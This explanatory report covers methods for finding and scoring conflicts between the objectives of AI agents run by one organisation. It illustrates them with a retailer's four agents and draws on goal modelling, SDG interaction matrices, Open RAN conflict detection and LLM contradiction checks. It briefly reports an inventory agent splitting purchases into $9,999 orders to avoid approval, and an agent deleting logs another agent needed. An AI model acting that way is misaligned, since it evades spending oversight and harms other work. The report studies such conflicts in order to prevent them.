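Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do before anyone builds it, have drawn goal models since the 1990s. van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a survey from 2001, explains the basic method, which he and others developed into an approach called KAOS. One starts with any goal and asks why the system should achieve it, which leads to a more general goal, and how, which leads to more specific ones. An AND-refinement lists subgoals that are together sufficient for the parent goal. An OR-refinement lists alternatives, any one of which is sufficient. For the inventory agent, this might give:

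- Customers can buy what they want when they want it, if all of these are true:
  - The retailer knows roughly what customers will want.
  - The website shows the correct stock.
  - Products arrive before they run out, in one of these ways:
    - The retailer keeps three months' stock.
    - The retailer reorders every week from a supplier that delivers in two days.

The last two lines show why it is worth writing down what each agent is meant to achieve before comparing their objectives. Holding three months' stock ties up a lot of money, while ordering weekly ties up little. So the cash-flow agent's objective conflicts with holding three months' stock, which is one way to achieve the inventory agent's goal, but perhaps hardly at all with the goal itself. A reader couldn't tell this from the instruction to maximise the share of orders filled from stock.

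KAOS also classifies goals by the behaviour they require, for example whether the system must achieve something once, maintain it, or optimise it. An achieve goal such as setting up a new employee has a natural end, but somebody has to choose a stopping condition for an optimise goal such as maximising margin. KAOS can also mark conflicts between goals and has formal methods for finding them.

Another notation, i*, gives more attention to relations between actors. *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) defines links that show whether a task or goal makes, helps, hurts or breaks a desired quality, such as low cost. Other links show that one actor depends on another. If the onboarding agent depends on an IT agent for a working account, the model can show whether the IT agent may choose its own method or must follow a prescribed one. However, a link between a task and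 a resource shows only that the actor needs the resource, not whether the actor will read it, change it or use it up.

*ArgRE* (2026), which builds on KAOS, rejects i* because it lacks the hierarchy needed to break requirements down over several levels. This criticism seems too harsh for the current version of i*, which has both AND- and OR-refinement. Either KAOS or i* is adequate for a one-page record.

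Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, applies i* to agentic systems. The model has five actors: a user, an operator, the agent system, and the providers of its language model and tools. The goal of executing a tool breaks down into parsing the request, validating its parameters, carrying out the action and returning the result. Validating the parameters helps security and safety, while carrying out the action hurts security and adds to costs. Yu used this method to examine ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with about 200 source files, and found that it had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. Linking each task to the qualities it affects is a good way to fill in the field for side effects. But Yu's model contains only one agent system, so the retailer would have to draw each of its agents as a separate actor to show one agent's task harming another agent's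 goal.

*4D-ARE* makes the more basic objection that goal models suit software that engineers write as code and that behaves consistently, whereas agents built on language models are probabilistic and take their instructions from prompts. This is a good reason not to predict an agent's behaviour from its goal model, but a weaker reason not to use the goal model to clarify what the principal wants, since that does not depend on how the agent works.

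### Four records for one retailer

Suppose a retailer runs four agents. Three have aims like those in Reid and colleagues' 2025 examples, and the fourth prepares accounts, equipment and payroll for new staff. The other details are illustrative.

| Field | Inventory | Cash flow | Pricing | Staff onboarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Head of supply | Finance director | Head of sales | Head of personnel |
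| Desired end state | Customers can buy what they want when they want it | The retailer can pay its bills without borrowing | Sales bring in a healthy profit | New staff can work from their first morning |
| Success measure | Share of orders filled from stock (maximise) | Money tied up in unsold stock (minimise) | Margin as a share of price (maximise) | Share of new staff fully set up on day one (maximise) |
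| Hard limits | No splitting of orders to avoid approval | No cancelling of orders a supplier has accepted | No price below cost | No access before a signed contract |
| Priorities, highest first | Filling orders; low stock costs | Paying bills on time; low stock; avoiding shortages | Total profit; margin per item | Payroll; accounts; equipment |
| Resources and permissions | Spends purchasing budget; creates purchase orders; needs finance director's approval above $10,000 | Reads accounts; can delay purchase orders | Reads sales and stock data; changes prices | Creates accounts; buys equipment with finance director's approval |
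| Side effects | Uses up cash and warehouse space | Can cause shortages | Changes how much customers buy | Adds to licence costs |
| Time span | Three months | One month | One day | From signed contract to first day |
| Stopping condition | Stock covers forecast demand | Stock value is at the monthly target | Prices for the day are set | Checklist is complete |

The tenth field is the same for all four agents. An agent that finds another agent blocking its work must leave the other's changes in place, report what it cannot do, and ask the chief operating officer.

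### How a record can hide a conflict

A common mistake is to record the metric instead of the goal. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that an agent may optimise a metric ruthlessly without improving the outcome the organisation cares about. This mistake can also make two agents with conflicting goals look aligned.

Suppose the retailer has 100 units of a product that costs it $12 and sells for $20. If 125 customers each order one, the inventory agent can fill 80% of the orders, and the margin is 40% of the price. The pricing agent raises the price to $30, and only 40 customers order. The inventory agent now fills every order, and the margin is 60%. Both metrics improve, so anyone comparing records of the metrics alone would conclude that higher prices help both agents. But 40 customers get the product instead of 100, profit before other costs falls from $800 to $720, and 60 units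 remain unsold. Customers put off by the price place no order, so they do not count against the inventory agent. If the records also state the end state each principal wanted, a reader can see that the price rise harmed what both wanted.

Another mistake is not stating which concern takes priority. Suppose the retailer records the inventory agent's goal as filling orders from stock without tying up more money than necessary, and the cash-flow agent's goal as keeping stock low without causing shortages. Each goal includes the other agent's concern, so the two look compatible. But then, before the holidays, the retailer needs $40,000 of a popular toy to meet forecast demand, while the cash-flow agent's monthly target allows only $25,000. The words "necessary" and "shortages" don't determine whether the retailer should buy the other $15,000 worth.

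The rankings in the table show that the inventory agent will try to spend the money and the cash-flow agent will try to stop the order. Each principal has ranked priorities only for their own agent, so the rankings don't show which agent should win. The chief operating officer has to decide that, and it is better to ask them in September than in December.

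## Comparing the agents' objectives pair by pair

The clash over the toy order is easy to find because both agents deal with purchase orders. Other conflicts involve agents whose principals rarely speak to each other, so nobody may think to compare their records. The simplest way to avoid missing these conflicts is to compare every agent with every other.

### Five questions for each pair

A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each agent has n−1 possible partners and multiplying by n counts every pair twice. The retailer's four agents make six pairs. Each pair needs two cells in the comparison matrix, one for each direction, because one agent can affect another without being affected in return, as when one agent deleted log files that another needed. The retailer's matrix therefore has 12 cells.

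Every cell records the answer to the same question: in this setting, if the first agent makes progress towards its objective, how does that affect the second agent's progress? The wording comes from research on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals for 2030 that range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. Different ministries pursue different goals, and success in one can help or harm another. For *A stakeholder group assessment of interactions*, groups of five or six people in Cambodia discussed pairs of goals at a two-day workshop in 2020. Each question began "In the Cambodia context", and the group agreed on a score and wrote a sentence or two explaining it. Both practices are worth copying, because naming the setting reminds people that the answer may be different elsewhere, and a written reason lets somebody else check the score.

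The general question is hard to answer in one go, so it helps to break it into five:

1. Can both desired end states hold at once?
2. Do the agents draw on the same resource?
3. Does one agent's success measure fall when the other's rises?
4. Does either agent change something the other relies on?
5. In what circumstances would these answers change?

If the two end states cannot hold together, as with one backend in both Rust and Go, the other answers hardly matter. Most pairs pass that test, and any trouble comes from what the agents share. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues imagine a team of agents with a common pool of credits for a software service, which refills every day. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out early and everyone's work stops, including that of agents that used very little. (A pool that is big enough for any two agents may still be too small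 for ten, which is a conflict that no pair shows.)

The answers to the last question are the boundary conditions. Every cell should have at least one, even if the pair looks harmless, because many pairs are neutral only while there is enough of some shared resource for both objectives.

### Two retail examples

Asking these questions about the inventory and cash-flow agents, which ended up fighting over $9,999 orders, would have led anyone to expect a conflict before the first order. The agents' end states are compatible in most months, but both agents act on the same purchase orders. More stock improves the inventory agent's success measure and worsens the cash-flow agent's, and the cash-flow agent can delay orders that the inventory agent relies on.

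They would probably not have predicted how it escalated, because each move was a reply to the previous one, and a cell records only how one objective affects another. But once the retailer knows from the cell that the two agents will conflict over orders, it can ask how each might get around the rules. An approval limit that applies to each order separately is an obvious rule to check.

In the other example in the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, which is harder to foresee, a forecasting agent notices a viral TikTok trend for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. It sends the forecast to an inventory agent and a pricing agent at the same time. The inventory agent places huge orders, assuming that prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%, so a $100 console would cost $350. Demand collapses just as the stock arrives, leaving the retailer with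 warehouses full of consoles that nobody will buy at that price.

Checking whether either agent changes something the other relies on would have revealed this conflict. The order quantity depended on the current price, which the pricing agent was about to change, and the new price probably depended on consoles being scarce, which the inventory agent was about to change. Comparing the agents' success measures would not have revealed the conflict, because a price rise can improve both measures, as it did when the price went from $20 to $30.

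### Three labels or seven points

The quickest way to record how two agents' objectives relate is to label the pair aligned, neutral or conflicting. Speed matters because decision-makers prioritize simple and flexible methods, as *Decision-making fitness of methods to understand Sustainable Development Goal interactions* (2022) found through a survey and interviews in Sweden.

But giving each pair a single label hides mixed motives. Ample stock gives the pricing agent more to sell, while price changes disrupt the inventory agent's plans, so "aligned" and "conflicting" are each partly right. Someone who treats the two effects as canceling out will label the pair "neutral" and stop examining it, even though this is the kind of pair that filled the warehouses with consoles.

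In *Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda*, Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues (2017) likewise consider it too simple to sort interactions between the UN goals into synergies and trade-offs. They use a seven-point scale that their co-author Måns Nilsson had helped to devise. The examples below apply the scale to agents.

| Score | Name | Effect on the other objective | Example |
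|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Achieving one achieves the other | Two agents must settle on one file format to exchange data |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Helps it | Better forecasts help an inventory agent order the right amount |
| +1 | Enabling | Creates conditions for it | An onboarding agent sets up a buyer, who can then approve orders |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant effect | Two agents read the same sales data |
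| −1 | Constraining | Limits the options for it | One agent books a meeting room, leaving fewer for another |
| −2 | Counteracting | Clashes with it | An agent builds up stock while another tries to reduce it |
| −3 | Cancelling | Makes it impossible | Two agents move one backend to different languages |

Recording strength as well as direction makes it easier to see which conflicts are serious. The middle levels of the scale are harder to tell apart, since it is often unclear whether an agent helps another or only creates conditions in which the other can succeed. The Cambodian workshop used a scale from "strongly restricting" to "strongly promoting", which is probably easier to apply because the levels in each direction differ only in strength. The numbers on both scales are ranks, so a −2 is worse than a −1 but not necessarily twice as bad, and totals and averages are of limited use.

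A single number also fails when the effect can go either way. *Situating Health Within the 2030 Agenda* scores most of its entries, but it marks the effect of energy access on child health with an exclamation mark and a note, because the effect depends on how a country expands access. A comparison of agents' objectives also needs the option of using a note instead of a score.

A reasonable compromise is to mark every cell with a plus, a minus or a zero, then use the seven-point scale for any pair with a nonzero cell. Each score should have its evidence next to it. Nilsson (2018) lists five sources: expert judgement, consultation with stakeholders, statistical correlations, case studies and models. New agents have no history to draw on, so most scores before deployment will be judgements, and people should not later mistake them for measurements.

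### The matrix for four retail agents

The next table fills in the 12 cells for the retailer, one per row, using the four records. The scores are judgements about an invented company, and a different retailer could reasonably score the cells differently.

| Effect of | On | Score | Reason | Boundary condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Cash flow | −2 | More stock ties up more money | Forecast demand needs more stock than the monthly target allows |
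| Cash flow | Inventory | −2 | Delayed orders cause shortages | It delays a product that is about to run out |
| Inventory | Pricing | +1 | Products in stock can earn a profit | Only heavy discounts will clear a surplus |
| Pricing | Inventory | −1 | Price changes make demand forecasts wrong | The price jumps after a large order has gone out |
| Inventory | Staff onboarding | 0 | Stock has no bearing on setting up staff | Large orders fill the finance director's approval queue just before new staff start |
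| Staff onboarding | Inventory | 0 | New staff use no stock | Equipment requests hold up approval of an urgent order |
| Cash flow | Pricing | −1 | Less stock means fewer sales | It delays the most profitable products |
| Pricing | Cash flow | +1 | Profit brings in cash | High prices leave stock unsold when bills are due |
| Cash flow | Staff onboarding | ? | It can delay purchase orders, which may include equipment | Cash is short when new staff need laptops |
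| Staff onboarding | Cash flow | −1 | Equipment and licences cost money | Many people start in a month when cash is short |
| Pricing | Staff onboarding | 0 | Prices have no bearing on accounts or equipment | A big sale makes the retailer hire many temporary staff at once |
| Staff onboarding | Pricing | 0 | Setting up staff does not change prices | A new account comes with permission to override prices |

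Inventory and cash flow are the only pair of agents that clearly harm each other. The pricing agent has a mixed relationship with each of them. Both of those pairs have scores of +1 and −1, which would average to a misleading zero.

The question mark is there because it is unclear from the records whether the cash-flow agent's permission to delay purchase orders covers laptops. Delaying laptops would not improve the agent's success measure, which counts only unsold stock, but it would help the agent pay bills on time, which is its highest priority. The score for this pair is about −2 if the permission covers equipment and 0 if it covers only stock. The finance director can settle this in a sentence, which should then go into the record.

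For the same reason, asking about success measures does not reveal the onboarding agent's effect on cash flow, but comparing the end states does. Laptops are not stock, so buying them does not change the cash-flow agent's measure, even though the purchase makes it harder for the retailer to pay its bills.

### How far raters agree

Two people who fill in the same cell may well disagree. *Animal Welfare and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (Keeling, Tunón and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence, from a workshop that used the seven-point scale. Twelve participants, mainly academics, independently scored how achieving each of the 17 goals would affect animal welfare and how better animal welfare would affect each goal. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for each of these 34 links averaged between two and three points and was never more than four.

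Keeling and colleagues say the participants' scores show good consensus, which seems generous. Scores for the effect of climate action on animal welfare ran from −2 to 2, so some participants expected harm and others expected benefit. For economic growth and decent work, they ran from −1 to 3. A range can overstate disagreement, since one unusual rater can widen it. There seems to be no published figure for how far agreement on this scale exceeds chance.

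No participant gave economic growth and decent work a zero. Keeling and colleagues suggest that participants may have had different countries, species or scenarios in mind, because the exercise did not specify a context. Agents' objectives are much narrower than "climate action", and good records specify the setting. Raters may therefore agree more often about agents' objectives, but nobody appears to have tested this.

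Weitz and colleagues scored how each of 34 targets for Sweden affects each of the others, which required 1,122 cells. The four of them divided up the cells, added notes where a score was not straightforward, and then checked all the scores together. Dividing the cells saves time, but it can't show how often two of them would have given the same score independently. They warn that any such scoring is contentious and that other experts might reach different results.

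With only a few agents, it is better for two people to score each cell separately and then compare scores. The principals of the two agents are good candidates because they know what they want, although each may play down the harm their own agent does. If the scorers disagree only about how strong an effect is, they can record the more serious score. If one expects help and the other harm, they are probably picturing different circumstances, and the cell should include both.

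### What standards and official guidance recommend

No published standard or government guidance appears to prescribe comparing agents' objectives pair by pair. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no established standards for governing multi-agent systems, and their 2026 report still calls for new standards for evaluating them. The report recommends testing the whole system in stages, starting with a few agents in an isolated environment.

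Official guidance covers related topics. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Agentic AI addendum*, asks government agencies to evaluate how agents interact, using defined metrics and adversarial scenarios. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners have published guidance on the security risks of agentic AI. In its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the Government of Canada favours tightly scoped internal workflows with limited permissions, in which public servants authorise any consequential action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 memo that followed a workshop with the Brookings Institution, discusses the need for shared terminology and better evaluation methods.

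A deployer who fills in a comparison matrix is using a method from policy analysis whose value for AI agents is unproven. The matrix should still be useful alongside the testing that Reid and colleagues recommend, because testers need to know which interactions to provoke and can use the boundary conditions as a list.

### Which pairs to compare first

The work grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs and 90 cells, and 50 agents make 1,225 pairs and 2,450 cells. At five minutes a cell, the retailer's matrix would take an hour, a ten-agent matrix would take a working day, and a 50-agent matrix would take about five weeks. A fifty-first agent would add 50 more pairs.

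Researchers on the UN goals face the same problem, since the goals' 169 targets give almost 30,000 interactions. *Linkages between the Sustainable Development Goals and health in Somalia* describes assessing them all as infeasible and instead covers 240 interactions among 16 of the goals. The Stockholm Environment Institute, where Weitz and colleagues worked, warns that completing a matrix can be tedious and that there is no short cut.

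Agents can affect each other only through something in their shared setting, which helps narrow down the pairs to compare. By going through each record once, somebody can list the agents that change or use up each budget, database, codebase, permission and busy manager, and the agents that rely on it. The pairs to compare first are those where one agent changes or uses up something the other needs. Suppose that, of 50 agents, eight edit the same codebase, six spend the same budget and five write to the same customers. If no agent is in more than one of these groups, that makes 28, 15 and 10 pairs, or 53 in total instead of 1,225.

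Fewer comparisons are also needed when some agents are copies of each other. If the 50 agents are copies of ten types, and every copy of a type has the same record and the same setting, 55 comparisons are enough. Of these, 45 are between different types and ten compare a type with itself, since two agents with identical instructions can conflict, as the Lisbon flight assistants did.

Among the remaining pairs, it makes sense to start with those with agents that can do something irreversible, such as paying money, deleting data or messaging customers. Pairs with different principals should come next, because nobody is already responsible for both agents.

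The short cut can miss conflicts over anything left off the lists. For example, the retailer's inventory and onboarding agents look unrelated unless somebody has listed the finance director's time as a resource. It is therefore worth comparing a few randomly chosen pairs that did not make the shortlist. If one of those pairs conflicts, its agents share something that nobody listed.

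## Finding conflicts with logic, profiling and language models

Whoever fills in a comparison matrix has to think up the boundary conditions, and some are hard to think of. Engineers in other fields have developed methods that help with the same problem. Software engineers derive the conditions with logic, and mobile-network engineers record what each control program does on its own and compare the recordings. More recently, researchers have had language models search large sets of written rules for contradictions.

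### Two telephone features

Telephone companies had to check pairs of features for conflicts long before AI agents existed. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, so that the customer can switch to it. Call forwarding on busy sends the second caller to another number. Each feature works well alone, but if a customer has both, the exchange cannot hold the second call and also send it elsewhere. Engineers call this problem feature interaction, and testing each feature separately could not reveal it.

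Call waiting and call forwarding conflict only when a call arrives on a busy line. Neither does anything on a free line, so a customer could have both for weeks without trouble. The survey *Requirements Interaction Management* (2003) applies the same idea to software requirements in general. Meeting one requirement can make another easier or harder to meet, and the environment affects both.

### Working backwards from a broken goal

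van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, dealt with goals that can all hold most of the time but become inconsistent in some circumstance. They called such goals divergent, and the circumstance is the boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, use the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. A check that asks only whether both goals can hold would find nothing wrong, because they do hold whenever the mine is dry or free of methane. They diverge when the water is high and methane is present.

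Formally, a circumstance is a boundary condition if it passes three tests:

- Given the known facts about the setting, the goals cannot all hold in that circumstance.
- Without any one of the goals, the rest can hold.
- The circumstance is more than a statement that the goals are not all met.

The second test excludes goals that have nothing to do with the conflict. The third stops true but useless statements, such as "the pump is breaking one of its rules", from counting as boundary conditions.

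The 1998 method finds these conditions by assuming that one goal has failed and working backwards to what could have forced the failure. van Lamsweerde (2000), in *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, gives an example from the control system for San Francisco's BART trains, in which a computer sends each train a commanded speed. Two goals apply whenever the train is under orders to hold or gain speed:

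- Safety: commanded speed ≤ actual speed + m, where m is a margin that depends on the distance to the next obstacle.
- Comfort: commanded speed > actual speed + 7 miles per hour, because a lower command may make the train accelerate uncomfortably.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Negate the comfort goal. At some moment, a train is under orders to hold or gain speed, and commanded speed ≤ actual speed + 7.
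2. Look for something that would force this. The safety goal already keeps the commanded speed at or below actual speed + m. If m ≤ 7, the commanded speed must also be at or below actual speed + 7.
3. Put the cause in place of the effect. At some moment, a train is under orders to hold or gain speed, and m ≤ 7.

The last line is the boundary condition. If a train is going at 30 miles per hour and the margin is 10, the computer can command 38, which satisfies both goals. If the margin is 5, the safety goal limits the command to 35, but the comfort goal requires more than 37. Van Lamsweerde resolves the conflict by keeping the safety goal unchanged and suspending the comfort goal whenever m ≤ 7.

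The method needs goals that can definitely fail. The retailer's cash-flow agent has to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock, and no amount clearly counts as failure. But its record also has a stopping condition that can fail, which is that stock value is at the monthly target. If the retailer ends January with too much stock, one possible cause is that the leftover toys are priced higher than the remaining customers will pay. The pricing agent's hard limit forbids any price below cost, so the two agents' objectives diverge when customers will not pay even that much, for example when they will pay at most $9 for a toy that cost the retailer $12. The matrix lists high prices as a danger to cash flow, but it does not include the possibility that the lowest permitted price may still be too high.

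The method's main weakness is that somebody has to supply facts missing from the agents' records, such as what customers will pay in January. In the games console case, nobody could have derived the warehouse full of unsold stock without first writing down that demand falls when the price rises. If the facts and formulas are right, the result is certain, but the logic can't show that a fact is missing or that a formula misstates what the principal wanted.

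Engineers no longer need to do the derivations by hand. Degiovanni and colleagues point out that the 1998 method, when automated, handled only goals that fitted certain templates and produced conditions in predetermined forms. Their tool builds a graph of every way to satisfy the goals, then looks for circumstances that the graph excludes. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate formulas and keeps the most promising. It found boundary conditions that related methods could not, and handled specifications that some of those methods could not. Such tools can also produce redundant or unhelpful conditions, so a person still has to read the output.

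### Recording what each program does alone

In an open radio access network, a mobile operator can install applications from several vendors to control the equipment that connects phones to the network. These applications were not written to work together. One may be designed to maximize download speeds and another to save energy.

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications control the same setting, much as the retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents both act on purchase orders. In an indirect conflict, they control different settings that affect each other or the same result, and the operator can observe the connection. For example, one application might switch off a base station while another is adjusting its transmission power. An implicit conflict is the same, except that the operator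 cannot observe the connection. The retailer would have one if its inventory and onboarding agents were both filling the finance director's approval queue and nobody tracked it.

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, describe a system for finding all three kinds before an operator installs the applications. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a set of operating conditions, such as the number of phones, how they move and how much data they use.
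2. The system runs each application under each condition in a sandbox, which is an isolated test network or a simulation of the real one. It logs the settings the application chooses and how well the network performs.
3. It turns each log into a distribution, which shows how often the application chose each setting and how often each level of performance occurred.
4. It draws a graph that links applications to the settings they control, and settings to the results they affect. If two applications lead to the same setting or result, they may conflict.
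5. For each such pair, it calculates how far apart the two distributions are.

PACIFISTA uses two distances to compare numerical data from a pair of applications, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that application A always gives broadband users 40 of the 50 available units of radio capacity, B always gives them 35, and C always gives them 5. One distance is the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which show the share of readings at or below each value. It is 1 both for A and B and for A and C, because the readings don't overlap in either case. This distance is good for detecting that two applications differ, but it does not show by how much. The other distance is the square root of the area between the curves, where the area is measured as a fraction of the full scale. It is about 0.32 for A and B and 0.84 for A and C. PACIFISTA averages this second distance over the results that the operator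 cares about to give the pair a severity score.

In the 2024 experiments, an application that maximised download speed reached about 4 megabits per second on its own. When it ran alongside one that saved energy, speed fell by about half, and the network used more capacity than the energy-saving application would have used alone. Both fell short of their goals because they kept overriding each other's settings. Even applications with similar goals could reduce users' speed by 16%.

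Some applications chose very different values for the same setting without causing harm. Two gave very different amounts of capacity to users who need fast responses but send little data, but the distance between the resulting queues of waiting data was only 0.01 because the smaller amount was already enough. Brach del Prever and colleagues conclude that it is generally wrong to say that two applications always conflict, because that depends on operating conditions. When demand is low, for example, the application that maximises speed also saves resources. The experiments covered a narrow range of conditions, with one base station and six devices in an emulated part of Rome.

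The same approach could work for AI agents. The retailer could run each agent alone in a copy of its systems, log everything the agent changes, and look for orders, prices or approvals that two agents both affect. This could reveal side effects that nobody put in the records. But there are three reasons not to rely on the distances to measure conflict between agents.

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so it cannot show that one agent harms another without being harmed in return. Identical agents also have identical profiles, so the two assistants trying to book the last seat to Lisbon would have a distance of zero, although their objectives conflict completely. Finally, an agent running alone has no other agents to react to. A solo profile of the inventory agent would probably not have included the $9,999 orders, which were a response to the cash-flow agent.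 Finding them would require running the agents together.

Later work on radio networks keeps the basic idea. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) applies PACIFISTA to applications that learn by trial and error. Other researchers have trained neural networks to learn which settings affect which results, for example in studies from 2024 and 2025 cited in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026). *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) cautions that methods used before deployment are only as accurate as the profiles and graphs they rely on. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) addresses the related problem of how closely the simulated network matches the real one.

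The industry has also started to add conflict management to its specifications. The O-RAN Alliance's 2026 documents cover conflicts between configurations and between policies, according to the survey *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026).

### Searching documents with a language model

Language models can read objectives as people wrote them, without formulas or a sandbox. The closest large test used workplace policies, which resemble agents' instructions because different people write them at different times. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. This is close to the definition of divergence, with the situation as the boundary condition.

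One of their collections had 100 documents from a local government, with 1,755 clauses that form about 1.5 million pairs. To narrow these down, a model first added a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and to whom it applies. The model also invented a clause that would contradict each real one, and the software looked for real clauses that resembled the invented clause. This left about 31,000 pairs. A small, cheap model reduced them to 490, and a stronger model then judged each pair, either alone or with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 as the final judge, on this collection and on a university's regulations.

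| Documents | What the judge read | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | The two clauses alone | 81 | 19 | 29 |
| Local government | The clauses and the text around them | 76 | 24 | 5 |
| University | The two clauses alone | 43 | 7 | 29 |
| University | The clauses and the text around them | 43 | 7 | 6 |

Including the surrounding text removed most of the false alarms, largely because policies often state a general rule and then an exception. But it can also lead a model to dismiss a real conflict. Of the 24 contradictions missed in the local government's documents, 16 had reached the judge, which rejected them, usually on the grounds that the two clauses covered different situations.

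A company would probably get worse results than these. The researchers wrote the contradictions themselves and inserted them into real documents, and invented contradictions may be easier to spot than accidental ones. They also did not count it as a false alarm when the system paired an inserted clause with the wrong clause. Still, the system found five contradictions that were already in real policies, which the researchers checked by hand. One was in the US Defense Department's rules for hiring civilians, where one volume puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses and another requires managers to choose the spouse if the spouse is among the best-qualified candidates. The rules conflict only when both kinds of candidate apply for the same job, so a manager could follow both for years without noticing the contradiction.

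Giving a model a whole document and asking for contradictions worked much worse. Sami and colleagues tried this with two other models, which found over 90% of the contradictions inserted within single documents but raised seven or eight false alarms for each real one they found. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) had a similar result with real privacy policies. Between 9.1% and 26.3% of the contradictions that the model reported were genuine, depending on the prompt. Older specialised tools found essentially none. Nobody had a complete list of the real contradictions in those policies, so it is unknown how many the model missed.

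Models can also give different answers on different runs. *Two Truths and A Lie* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a broader task, judging the quality of software requirements. The model's median accuracy was 74%, but individual runs ranged from about 67% to 80%, with many misses and false alarms.

*ConInstruct* (2025) comes closer to agents, because it tests whether models notice conflicts within a user's instructions. GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 84.9%, against 49.4% for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of real conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.) Small models missed more conflicts. Newer models than those in these studies may well do better, but there seems to be no published test of whether models notice conflicts between the objectives of separate agents.

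Two findings suggest that such a test would be harder. In the local government's documents, Sami and colleagues' models found 82–94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55–59% of those between documents. Each agent normally has its own record, so conflicts between agents would appear between documents. Most of these conflicts are also conditional, and *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models reading retrieved text had more trouble with conditional contradictions than with plain ones between two statements.

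The usual question, whether two objectives contradict each other, is also too narrow. For "maximise margin" and "maximise the share of orders filled", a model should answer no, because a company can try to do both. The model may do better if it is asked how one agent's progress affects the other's, as in the comparison matrix, and then asked for a specific situation in which the two objectives would clash.

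### Which method to use

The methods need different inputs, so the choice depends partly on what a deployer already has.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it fails on ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Goals and relevant facts, written as formulas | The goals, as written, cannot all hold under the condition it finds | Somebody must first decide what phrases such as "a healthy profit" mean exactly |
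| Profiling | Working agents, a realistic sandbox and a list of conditions to try | Nothing beyond a record of behaviour in the conditions tried | It ignores the wording, so it cannot show whether the behaviour is what the principal wanted |
| Language model | The records as people wrote them | Nothing, since it can miss real conflicts and report false ones | It may miss conflicts that depend on unwritten facts, or wrongly decide that two rules cover different situations |

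It makes sense for most deployers to start with a language model, because the records are already in ordinary language and a run costs little. The model should read both complete records, since a single line may leave out the exception that resolves an apparent conflict. Several runs are better than one. If the model has to describe the situation in which the conflict would happen, anyone who knows the business can quickly reject a false alarm by judging whether that situation could arise.

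Missed conflicts are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody sees them. Sami and colleagues' best system missed about a quarter of the contradictions in the local government's documents, so finding no conflict with a model is not a good reason to change a cell in the matrix to zero. It makes more sense to use the model to add boundary conditions than to remove them.

Logic takes more work, but it is worth using for a few pairs, mainly those where a clash could do something irreversible and the goals already contain numbers, such as spending limits, deadlines and minimum prices. Even an informal derivation, like the one for the leftover toys, makes people state the facts they rely on. Profiling is possible only once the agents exist, but it is the only one of the three methods that can reveal a side effect the agents' designers did not know about.

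## Measuring how strongly two objectives conflict

The comparison matrix gives the retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents a −2 in both directions. The score is a rank, so it doesn't show how much money is at stake. Psychologists, game theorists and AI researchers have proposed measures with finer scales, but these need more information than the matrix does, and some measure something other than conflict.

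### Correlating the payoffs

The simplest measure is the correlation between two agents' payoffs across all possible outcomes. It is +1 if the points on Schelling's plot lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line, and in between otherwise. To calculate it for the prisoner's dilemma, one finds each agent's average payoff, which is 2.25, and then how far its payoff in each outcome is from that average.

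| Outcome | Payoffs | First agent's difference | Second agent's difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | (3, 3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Only the second grabs | (0, 5) | −2.25 | 2.75 | −6.1875 |
| Only the first grabs | (5, 0) | 2.75 | −2.25 | −6.1875 |
| Both grab | (1, 1) | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5625 |

The products add up to −10.25. Each agent's squared differences add up to 14.75, and dividing the first total by the second gives about −0.69. If the agents' totals of squares differed, the divisor would be the square root of those two totals multiplied together. The same calculation gives +1 for the aligned table, 0 for the neutral one and −1 for the opposed one. The objectives in the prisoner's dilemma partly conflict by this measure, because the two unequal outcomes are further from the average than the two equal ones.

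In 1978, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published a closely related measure, the index of correspondence. They split each person's payoffs into the effects of their own action, the other person's action, and how the two actions combine. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from grabbing to restraint loses 1.5 on average, while the other agent gains 3.5. The index is negative mainly because these two effects have opposite signs.

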